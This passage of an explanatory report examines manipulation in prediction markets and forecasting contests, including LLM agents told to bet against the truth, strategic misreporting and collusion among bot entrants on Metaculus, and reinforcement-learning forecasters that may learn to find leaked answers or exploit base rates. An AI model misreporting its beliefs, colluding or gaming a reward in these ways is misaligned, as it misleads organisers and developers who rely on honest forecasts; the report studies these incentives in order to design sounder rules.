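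Dai and colleagues then classified a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of these periods and made at least $2,000 across them. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. The table gives each group's profit before fees, up to 8 April 2026.

| Group | Manipulated periods | Other periods |
|---|---|---|
| 821 suspected manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| 227 market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
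| All other wallets, mostly retail traders | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These totals partly reflect how the researchers selected the wallets and periods. They inferred intent from profits, so the wallets they chose were certain to have made money in the periods used to choose them. The owners of some of the 821 wallets may have been lucky or had other information. The researchers also counted the top tenth of periods as manipulated, which fixed the share in advance. The Binance records give the price, size and direction of each trade but not the trader, so nobody has matched the wallets to the Bitcoin orders. The timing suggests that software placed many of the orders, but the data can't distinguish a simple bot from an AI model.

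Dai and colleagues give two reasons why hedging, the obvious innocent explanation, doesn't fit. A market maker that has sold Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying Bitcoin. But when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so the market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Pushes often reversed the outcome in those periods. Second, market makers built up their positions gradually over the five minutes, while the matching Bitcoin purchases came in a burst at the end.

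The subsidy argument does not apply to the Bitcoin case because the manipulator expects to make money. She is also the best-informed trader in the market, since she knows what she is about to do. If her push works a third of the time, her purchase at 8 cents is a good forecast, though it comes true because she changed the event. To correct her, another trader would have to recognise the push and sell Bitcoin against it within seconds. Polymarket's market makers mostly withdrew instead. Shortly before the close of near-even periods, they offered about 64% less than the pattern in other periods would predict.

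Dai and colleagues proposed a longer contract, which gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its opening price, so one order can decide the result less often. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule and had only about 7% extra order flow in its last ten seconds. The other remedy is to settle on an average price. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much.

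Polymarket adopted the second remedy in August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study. Dai and colleagues applied the same rule to the 79 days before the change and identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In the 79 days after it, those wallets made $8,000 in such periods. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because wallets selected for past luck would have done worse afterwards anyway.

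The trading on Binance is more convincing evidence. Before Polymarket changed its settlement rule, the surge in the final seconds was still more than three times as large in near-even periods as in others. Afterwards, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People buying Bitcoin for unrelated purposes would have had no reason to trade differently after the change.

### Simulated whales

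Some traders are rich enough to move a price by themselves, and they may sincerely believe in the position they take. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market on an election with such a trader, usually called a whale. The agents were simple sets of rules, not language models. Each received a noisy signal of the true state of the race and updated its estimate according to

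new estimate = (1 − s) × (signal − bias) + s × old estimate

where s measures stubbornness. An agent that starts out wrong and then receives accurate signals keeps a fraction s of its error at each step. After five steps, an agent with s = 0.3 has lost almost all of the error, while one with s = 0.9 still has 59% of it.

The whale had a large budget and a biased estimate. Over a wide range of settings, the other agents corrected the price quickly. The size and duration of the distortion depended on the whale's budget multiplied by the size of its bias, so doubling either roughly doubled the distortion. The distortion lasted longer when the other agents were stubborn or copied the market price, and in some conditions the price swung back and forth before settling.

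The simulation supports the conditions of the subsidy argument, but it can't show how often real markets meet them, because the researchers chose how fast the agents learn. The simulated price is also the same whether the whale is lying or mistaken.

### Language models told to bet against the truth

Few experiments have put AI models in the manipulator's role. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, trade in an LMSR market. The 50 questions came from TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Each agent started with $100 and carried its balance from one question to the next. The researchers told some agents to bet against the truth.

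| Agents betting against the truth | Market picks the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 67.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 59.2% |
| 8 of 10 | 58.8% |
| 9 of 10 | 59.6% |

An agent answering alone was right 70.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The market still did somewhat better than chance with nine saboteurs. When the agents debated instead of trading, accuracy with nine saboteurs fell to 44%.

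This result may overstate how well markets resist sabotage, because the saboteurs were not very effective. If each had bet against what an honest copy would say, the errors of honest and dishonest agents should have had a correlation of about −0.70, since the correlation between honest agents was about 0.70. The actual figure was −0.33, which suggests that the model often failed to carry out the instruction. A stronger model might do much more damage.

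In another version, the researchers gave the saboteurs a rule to skip a trade when the market price was too strongly against them. The saboteurs skipped about 45% of their trades, and accuracy with nine of them rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence. Manipulators who cared about trading losses might behave this way, but one with an outside interest may be willing to accept the losses.

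The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents stay sincere when they have an incentive not to. These agents bet against the truth because they were instructed to, and nobody offered to pay them for moving the price. The questions had known answers, so the agents weren't forecasting.

The honest agents revealed a more serious weakness. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they can't correct one another. If the average correlation between the errors of N agents is ρ, they are worth about

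N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten agents and ρ = 0.70, that is about 1.4. Adding agents barely helps, since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, and Begin and colleagues measured nearly the same value with 40 agents as with five. Combining different models was better. Across four model families the correlation was about 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 forecasters.

Part of the similarity comes from preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer people prefer. Tulu 3's developers released versions from before and after this stage. Preference optimisation raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. TruthfulQA may exaggerate the problem, because its questions target mistakes that many models learn from the same texts.

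The subsidy argument depends on how many traders can independently tell that a price is wrong. A thousand agents built on one model have plenty of money and monitor the market constantly. But a false news story that fools one of them will probably fool most of the others, and their trades may then hold the price at the manipulated level.

### Why manipulators are harder to spot than wash traders

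Wash trading leaves a pattern in the trading record because the owner's wallets keep trading with each other and return to their original positions. A manipulator instead buys from strangers and may hold the contracts until the market settles. The network method that flagged a quarter of Polymarket's volume as suspicious would correctly give the manipulator's wallet a low wash-trading score, because the position and the risk are real.

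In 2024 a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily pushed up Trump's price. A manipulator could have made the same purchases as someone who was sure Trump would win. Trump's victory doesn't show which the trader was, because a manipulator can also back the winner.

How someone trades can hint at their motive. A buyer who thinks a contract is underpriced normally spreads purchases out to avoid driving up the price. The TradeSports seller instead accepted terrible prices within minutes. Rhode and Strumpf note that the seller might have been hedging a bet elsewhere or testing how the market would react, though there were cheaper ways to do both. A trader with news that is about to become public also has good reason to hurry.

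A quick price reversal suggests that a trade contained no information, but prices also reverse when an honest trader makes a mistake. The Manifold experiment shows that the effect of a trade placed to move a price can last for months, so a lasting price change doesn't rule out manipulation.

The best evidence is often in another market, or in what the trader stands to gain outside the market. On Polymarket, the suspected Bitcoin manipulators held contracts that paid off. The burst of trading behind those payoffs appeared only in Binance's records. Binance can see which accounts placed those orders, and matching those accounts to the owners of the 821 wallets would be much stronger evidence of intent than the profits are.

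## Forecasting contests entered by AI systems

A forecasting contest puts the same questions to all its entrants and pays those who forecast best. Most contests score each forecast with a proper rule, such as the Brier score, and there is no market price or trading volume to manipulate. Under a proper rule, honest forecasting is the best strategy for an entrant who wants to maximize its average score, but an entrant who wants to beat everyone else may do better by reporting a forecast that differs from its true belief.

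### When only the top score pays

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one question and two entrants, where the better score takes the whole prize. Agent A believes the event has an 80% chance, and Agent B believes 90%. If both report honestly, A wins only if the event doesn't happen, so A gives itself a 20% chance of winning. If A reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 80%. The false report worsens A's expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825, but the prize depends only on whose score is better.

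If B knows what A is doing, it should report 0.96, and the two can keep raising their reports until both reach 1. They then tie, and neither gains by going lower, because a lower report would win only if the event did not happen. The organiser learns that both agents think the event is likely, but can't tell that one believes 0.8 and the other 0.9.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes them look overconfident even when their beliefs are well calibrated (events they consider 80% likely happen about 80% of the time). A reader who understands this incentive can correct for it, but needs some idea of how much each entrant wanted to win.

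People do play contests this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to forecast US college basketball games. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". An AI agent instructed to win could do the same.

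Exaggeration may not always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages in practice and can make use of honest reports.

### How luck rewards noise

With many entrants, even a perfect forecaster may have to misreport to win. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won.

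For example, if every event has a true probability of 0.5, a perfect forecaster reports 0.5 each time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who picks 0.4 or 0.6 at random has a worse expected total, 26, but about a 15% chance of beating 25. Among 300 entrants with larger and smaller errors, Aldous expects a winning score of about 23, which the perfect forecaster can't reach by reporting honestly. A perfect forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore add some noise to the forecasts.

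More questions reduce the role of luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, but only 2% over 400. Aldous' result also depends on his assumptions. When he assumed that even the best entrants were off by 15 points, better forecasters were more likely to win. He also assumed that entrants make independent errors, but bots built on the same language model tend to make similar errors, so there are fewer chances for one to win by luck.

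### How Metaculus pays its bots

Metaculus runs the best-documented contest for AI forecasters three times a year. It reports that 173 bots entered the spring 2026 season, including 111 from outside developers, who competed for $50,000. The 297 scored questions covered topics such as Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

The prizes are not winner-take-all. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each forecast earns a peer score:

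peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pⱼ)

where p is the probability that the bot gave to what actually happened, and the pⱼ are the probabilities that the other entrants gave to it. If a bot reports 0.7 and everyone else reports 0.5, the bot gets +34 points if the event happens and −51 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is proper, and subtracting other people's scores doesn't change the best report. Metaculus then adds up each bot's points, squares the total, and divides the money in proportion to the squares. Bots with negative totals get nothing.

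Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* imagines five forecasters, 30 questions and a prize pool of $1,000. One forecaster always gets +40, an equally good one joins halfway through, and a third always gets +10. The other two have negative scores. The totals of the first three are 1,200, 600 and 300, so the formula gives them $762, $190 and $48. (Metaculus has since stopped paying prizes below $50 and gives that money to higher scorers, so the forecaster with 300 points would now get nothing.)

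Squaring creates a small incentive to gamble. The expected value of a squared total is the square of the expected total plus its variance, so a less predictable total is worth more. Since a bot's score depends on how its reports differ from its rivals', the bot can add variance by moving its reports further from theirs. The table shows the best report for a bot that believes the probability is 0.7 when all the others report 0.5, assuming its report has little effect on the other bots' totals.

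| Bot's expected total for the contest | Best report |
|---|---|
| 5,000 points | 0.704 |
| 1,100 points | 0.72 |
| 500 points | 0.745 |

The leading bots in spring 2026 had about 5,000 points, so reporting their true probabilities was almost exactly the best strategy for them. This supports Metaculus' description of the rule as "essentially proper" when a contest has enough independent questions. The incentive to misreport is stronger for weaker bots and in short contests. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. If the same prize rule applies there, a bot as good as the spring winner would score about 1,100 points on average and should report 0.72. A bot that expects to finish just below zero, or just short of a $50 prize, has the most to gain from a gamble.

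Prizes proportional to the total itself would largely avoid this. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that Metaculus considered them but found they spread the money too thinly. In past contests, squared peer scores would have given the best forecaster an average of 21% of the money and the top ten 73%.

### Skill and luck in the spring 2026 results

The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points per question (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the tenth-place bot averaged 13.9 (9.2 to 18.6). *FutureEval Spring Results* concludes that none of the top ten clearly stood out. Yet GreeneiBot2's total was 45% higher than the tenth bot's, which would make its prize about twice as large.

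A high rank still predicted accuracy on new questions, even though the order among the leaders was not very informative. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on questions that only bots had answered, then compared the team's combined forecasts with those of ten professional human forecasters on 99 other questions. The bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, a difference that chance could explain. Adding lower-ranked bots made the team clearly worse.

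Because Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, a bot with a good average over 51 questions finished only 41st. This ranking rewards answering more questions, but unlike an activity reward, it gives no credit for an entry that is no better than the average of the others.

### Whether the bots exaggerate

Metaculus has not published a measure of how much its bots shade their forecasts to win prizes. The limited evidence suggests that any shading is towards caution. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 38% of the winners who answered a survey about the fall 2025 season capped their forecasts at a minimum and a maximum, including 47% of the top 15 and 29% of the lower half of winners. A cap protects a bot from losing hundreds of points on one confident mistake. An honest forecaster who sometimes misreads the news should want that protection too. The survey covers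 only developers who answered, and other differences between their bots could explain the results.

Many developers also adjust forecasts after the language model produces them. Metaculus found that a standard statistical correction, fitted to past results, improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Such a correction can turn a model's 0.8 into 0.85, the same number an exaggerating contestant might submit. The 0.85 forecast is sincere if the whole system, including the correction, would also act on it. One developer quoted in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* gave up on this kind of fixed adjustment during the spring season.

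An organiser can tell whether a bot's adjustments correct timid forecasts or exaggerate its beliefs by checking its calibration over many questions. If events that the bot puts at 0.9 happen 90% of the time, the adjustments are correcting timid forecasts. If those events happen 80% of the time, the bot is either exaggerating or overconfident, and the organiser could tell which only from its other choices.

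### Copying the crowd

The Metaculus community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, is more accurate than most individual forecasters, so a contestant could do respectably by copying it. Metaculus mainly guards against this by hiding the prediction during the period that counts for scoring. In spring 2026 it also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

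Copying from elsewhere is harder to stop, and Metaculus hasn't always tried. Its 2024 rules let bots use any resource generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts on other platforms. The basic rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* for spring 2026 require bots to forecast without a human in the loop and to explain each forecast in a comment, but do not ban copying. One developer said that combining market prices and community forecasts with historical frequencies had helped more than clever prompting. Combining sources in this way is sensible forecasting, but a bot that submits an unchanged market price gives the organiser no new information.

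Imitating the crowd doesn't guarantee a good score either. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the community prediction. In the fall 2025 contest, the tuned version averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Metaculus lists several untested explanations, including that some community forecasts were out of date.

Copying is a larger concern for ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Metaculus, half of its questions come from prediction markets or forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Manifold, and the other half come from data series such as economic statistics. On a Polymarket question, an entrant with access to the market price could submit it as a forecast and match the market's score without doing research. The data-series questions have no market price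 to copy, so scores on the two halves are best examined separately.

For market questions, a more informative measure is how much the agent's score improves on that of the market price at the time of the forecast. If the price is 0.60, an agent reports 0.70 and the event happens, the agent's Brier score is 0.09 and the price's is 0.16, an improvement of 0.07. An agent that copies the price always has an improvement of zero.

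### Several entries from one owner

An owner with two entries can sometimes guarantee a rank prize. In the example with Agent B at 0.90, if the owner entered 0.85 and 0.95, one of the two would win whatever the outcome. Even without knowing the rivals' reports, an owner could enter 0 and 1 on a single question, and one of the entries would get a perfect score. Covering every combination of outcomes on ten questions would take 1,024 entries, which software could submit without much difficulty.

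Contests therefore limit entries. Metaculus allows each user one prize-eligible bot and can inspect its code. Its general contest rules, last updated in June 2025, disqualify anyone who enters more than once (Metaculus, 2025). The limit matters more because Metaculus can offer entrants free use of language models with computing credits donated by AI companies.

Two bots, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, finished second and fifth in spring 2026. Their names suggest a common developer, but Metaculus doesn't say who owns them or whether both could win prizes. Entering an extra bot that isn't eligible for a prize doesn't break the rules. Metaculus doesn't mention duplicate entries in its analysis of the season.

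When a contest pays every entrant for accuracy and gives no prize for rank, entrants don't need to beat anyone, but there is another way to profit from several entries. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proved that forecasters who disagree can always earn more in total by agreeing on what to report. Suppose each entrant earns 1 − (y − x)², where y is the report and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one entrant believes 0.4 and the other 0.8, reporting those beliefs earns them a total of 1.60 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. If both report 0.6 instead, the totals rise to 1.68 and 1.28.

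| Reports | Joint pay if the event happens | Joint pay if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.28 |

Together, the two forecasters gain 0.08 whether or not the event happens, with no risk and no new information. In general, the gain is the sum of the squared distances between each belief and the average belief, so doubling the disagreement quadruples the gain. The payer sees both forecasters report 0.6 and never learns that one of them thought the event unlikely.

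Chun and Shachter found that logarithmic scores have the same weakness. On Metaculus's scale, two bots that believed 0.4 and 0.8 could both report 0.62 and together gain about 18 points on one question, nearly as much as GreeneiBot2 averaged. When each entrant's pay depends on doing better than the others, the group's gain reduces the pay of entrants outside it.

To collude, people have to find partners, agree on a number and trust each other to share the money. Copies of one model with a single owner don't need to do this, because the owner collects all the payments and can average the forecasts before submitting them. The copies will usually disagree enough to make averaging worthwhile, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probability for the same case changes from one attempt to the next. If ten copies give probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.1, reporting the average gains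 0.1 points per question, or $10 if a point is worth $100. This collusion is also hard to detect, because an organiser would expect copies of the same model to give similar answers anyway.

Averaging is legitimate in itself. Of the fall 2025 winners in Metaculus' survey, 86% combined several forecasts into one, which generally improves accuracy. A copy that sees the others' answers and revises its belief to 0.6 is also reporting sincerely. The problem arises when the owner enters the average ten times and collects ten payments for it. A payer who uses a Brier-type score and needs only the average forecast loses no information, as Chun and Shachter acknowledge, but still pays more for that forecast.

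### A lottery for each question

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while an entrant can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result. They propose a lottery in which accuracy determines each entrant's chance of winning.

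With n entrants, entrant i wins the lottery for a question with probability

f = 1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others)

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (y − x)². Everyone starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with relative accuracy. The table returns to Agent A, which believes 0.8 and faces a rival at 0.9.

| A's report | A's expected chance if the best score wins | A's expected chance in the lottery |
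|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating now lowers A's chance of winning by about one percentage point. The guarantee holds whatever the other entrants report. It also doesn't depend on A's attitude to risk, because there is only one prize to win or lose.

For a contest with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues offer two versions. One draws a question at random and gives the whole prize to the winner of that question's lottery. Honest reporting is then the best strategy even when the questions are related, but with n entrants, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, however accurate it is. The other version holds a lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the most accurate entrant wins approaches certainty. But honesty is guaranteed to be best only if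 news about one question tells an entrant nothing about the others, and a dozen questions about the same election would not meet that condition.

A contest with a lottery for each question can need a very large number of questions before the more accurate forecaster is likely to win. On events with a true probability of 0.5, if the best total score wins, a perfect forecaster beats one who is off by 10 percentage points about 84% of the time over 100 questions. With a lottery for each question, the perfect forecaster's chance is about 54%, and reaching 84% takes roughly 10,000 questions. In a contest the size of Metaculus' spring season, even a bot with the highest possible chance in every lottery would win only 3.4 of the 297 on average. An average bot would win 1.7, but the luckiest of 172 average bots would probably win six. Some of this randomness is unavoidable. Witkowski and colleagues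 proved that, for one question and two entrants, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

The lottery also gives an uninformed entrant a good reason to take part. Suppose 173 bots compete for a single prize of $50,000, and the others have an average Brier score of 0.16. A bot that reports 0.5 on every question has an expected prize of $263 in the version that draws one question, only $26 less than an equal share of the prize. An owner who could enter fifty such bots would expect to win more than $13,000 without doing any research, so the limit on entries matters even more than in an ordinary contest.

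The lottery also does not prevent coordination. In a contest with two other entrants, those who believe 0.4 and 0.8 can raise their combined chance of winning by 1.3 percentage points if both report 0.6, whether or not the event happens.

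## AI models trained on forecasting scores

Forecasting contests award prizes to the owners of existing bots. Developers also use forecasting scores to change the model itself through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The model receives no money, but like a paid agent, it may learn to collect the reward without using the judgement its developers intended.

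### From a resolved question to an update

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B on questions about past events, hiding any news from after each forecast's date. Training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the typical gap between its probabilities and how often events happened.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to compare scoring rules. One of its questions was whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March 2026 that it was ending or suspending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. Training on such a question takes five steps.

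1. The model receives the question and news from no later than a cutoff date, here 15 January 2026.
2. It reasons in writing and reports a probability. It does this eight times from scratch, and the answers usually differ.
3. A separate program with access to later news supplies the outcome, 1 or 0.
4. A scoring rule turns each report and the outcome into a reward.
5. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. It then adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

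Suppose there are only four attempts, the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, and the event happens.

| Report | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.255 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.015 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.075 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.195 |

When a question ends in Yes, a report of 1 would have earned the most, so the update pushes the model's forecast towards 1, however unlikely Yes was. The model learns probabilities only because many questions resemble one another. If 70% of the questions with similar evidence end in Yes, the upward and downward pushes balance when the model reports 0.7.

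The scoring rule makes 0.7 the best report, but whether the model learns to report it also depends on the number of questions, the length of training and how the program calculates each update.

### One ideal report, five different models

Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule. They kept the other settings the same, including the 7,076 training questions and the 200 training steps. They then tested each copy on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question.

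Besides the Brier score, they used the logarithmic score, the spherical score and two rules from the beta family, which a designer can tune to be most sensitive to errors in a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 0.5. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so random guessing would score 50%.

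| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% | 2,692 |

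All five trained models were more accurate than the original, and all gave far more low probabilities. They differed most in calibration, which Beta(8,8) improved little, probably because this rule hardly distinguishes between low probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, lowering the forecast from 0.15 to 0.05 raises the Brier reward by 2% of its full range, but the Beta(8,8) reward by only about 0.02%. The best report is the same under both rules, but Beta(8,8) barely rewards the model for moving towards it.

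The Brier-trained model's small lead on the Brier score is probably luck. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The models still differed in the kind of error they made. Turtel and colleagues estimated that the Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes but also more random variation. An owner who averages several forecasts may therefore prefer a Brier-trained model, while one who acts on a single forecast may prefer the steadier log-trained model.

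These results come from one model and one set of questions. The models also wrote very different amounts, so longer reasoning may account for some of the differences.

### Updates that move the target

GRPO, a common training method, takes each reward's difference from its group's mean and divides it by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues showed that this division can change which forecast the training favours, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper.

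Suppose the right probability is 0.8 and half of the model's reports are 0.7 and half 0.9. If the event happens, the Brier rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If it doesn't, they are −0.49 and −0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Dividing by these numbers gives the first case four times as much relative weight as it should have. With large groups, training behaves as if the probability were

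(0.8/0.04) / (0.8/0.04 + 0.2/0.16) = 0.94

Once the reports cluster around 0.94, the same calculation gives a target of about 0.98, so the model keeps moving towards certainty.

Ye and colleagues trained a model with and without the division, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They tested it on questions with several possible answers, where the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the answers and runs from 0 to 2. The model scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, compared with 0.731 before any training. Its top choice was right about equally often with and without the division, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage. (Turtel and colleagues left the division out, so it can't explain the differences among their five models.)

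A reward can also favor the right behavior too weakly for a model to learn much from it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster, a method for questions where the model must name an answer and state its confidence. With a Brier-type reward, a right answer at confidence u earns 1 − (1−u)² and a wrong one loses u². A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated at 5% confidence, has an expected reward of only 0.0025, hardly better than answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Adding one point for a right answer raises this to 0.0525 and doesn't change which confidence is best. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and its accuracy improved without hurting its Brier score.

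### Evidence not found and evidence misread

Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet, a system that trains an agent to find its own evidence, whereas developers chose the evidence in the training described so far. The agent can search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations before it gives a probability for each possible answer. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. They asked about each event on several dates, which made 3,965 tasks, and scored every forecast against the final outcome.

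An agent's avoidable loss can be divided into two parts. The information gap is the loss from failing to find evidence that was in the archive. The reporting gap is the loss from giving a number that doesn't match the evidence the agent did find.

For example, suppose the articles an agent has read support a probability of 0.7, but the agent reports 0.6. In half of such cases the whole archive would support 0.9, and in the other half 0.5. The information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, is the average squared distance between the report and the probability the whole archive supports.

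A forecast with a reporting gap can still be sincere, if the agent believes the number it reports.

On 230 later events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the agent found before and after training. They had both versions of the model forecast from each set without further research.

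| Evidence | Original model's Brier score | Trained model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Articles found before training | 0.702 | 0.642 |
| Articles found after training | 0.686 | 0.628 |

Better use of the articles accounts for about 0.06 of the improvement, or roughly four fifths, and better articles account for about 0.015. But even with no evidence, the trained model was 0.035 better than the original. Without evidence, the original model did worse than it would have if it had given every outcome the same probability, which suggests that training partly taught it to be less overconfident in general. The better articles also helped two models that AlphaBet had not trained, improving GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.011 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.012.

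Training an agent on evidence that someone else has collected may even make it worse at research. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies fixed articles. When that version had to find its own evidence, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original model.

### Leaked answers

Training on past questions only works if the model can't look up what happened. Many developers rely on a search engine's date filter to prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, the filtered results included at least one page with important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer.

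For example, a question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article displayed beside a link to news of a December 2023 launch. Checking the date on the page doesn't solve the problem either, because one page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

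El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, almost the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked heavily. The gap would be smaller on a typical question, since they chose these 93 for their leaks. But training would reward searches that find such pages, so the agent could become better at finding leaks instead of at forecasting.

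The model may also have learned the outcome from its original training data. Telling it to ignore what it learned about later events doesn't work reliably, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

A model can guess the answer from the way the developers chose the questions, even with a clean archive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that gets this question in 2025 and knows that it has already been resolved can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. The paper also describes a leak that arises only in training, where an update on who won an election helps the model answer a later question about who would win the primaries.

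The best test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that also trains on such questions, assigning the reward once the outcome is known. A quicker test is to compare the model's scores when it uses live search with its scores when it uses a frozen archive. Ye and colleagues used such an archive, and all their training events took place after the release of GLM-4.5-Air. But their article dates mostly come from the pages' own metadata, so some leaks could remain.

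### Base rates

Most events that people ask about don't happen. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 30% of Metaculus yes-or-no questions resolve Yes, and in Turtel and colleagues' test set 28.5% did. Answering 0.285 to every question in that set would give a Brier score of 0.204, well below the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

A good forecaster also starts from how often similar events happen. But a model can learn the habits of whoever wrote the questions. In a new set where half of the events happen, a constant forecast of 0.285 would get a Brier score of 0.296, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

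The original gpt-oss-120b beat the best constant forecast by 0.018 in Brier score, and the Brier-trained version beat it by 0.039. More than half of the estimated improvement came from correcting a bias shared across the original model's forecasts. The model's ranking score, which a constant forecast can't raise above 50%, rose only from 72.5% to 75.1%. Training therefore improved the model's ability to tell questions apart, but by less than the Brier score suggests. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models mostly did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate on 300 Kalshi questions.

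A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informed. In Paleka and colleagues' example of a papal election, a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any of them.

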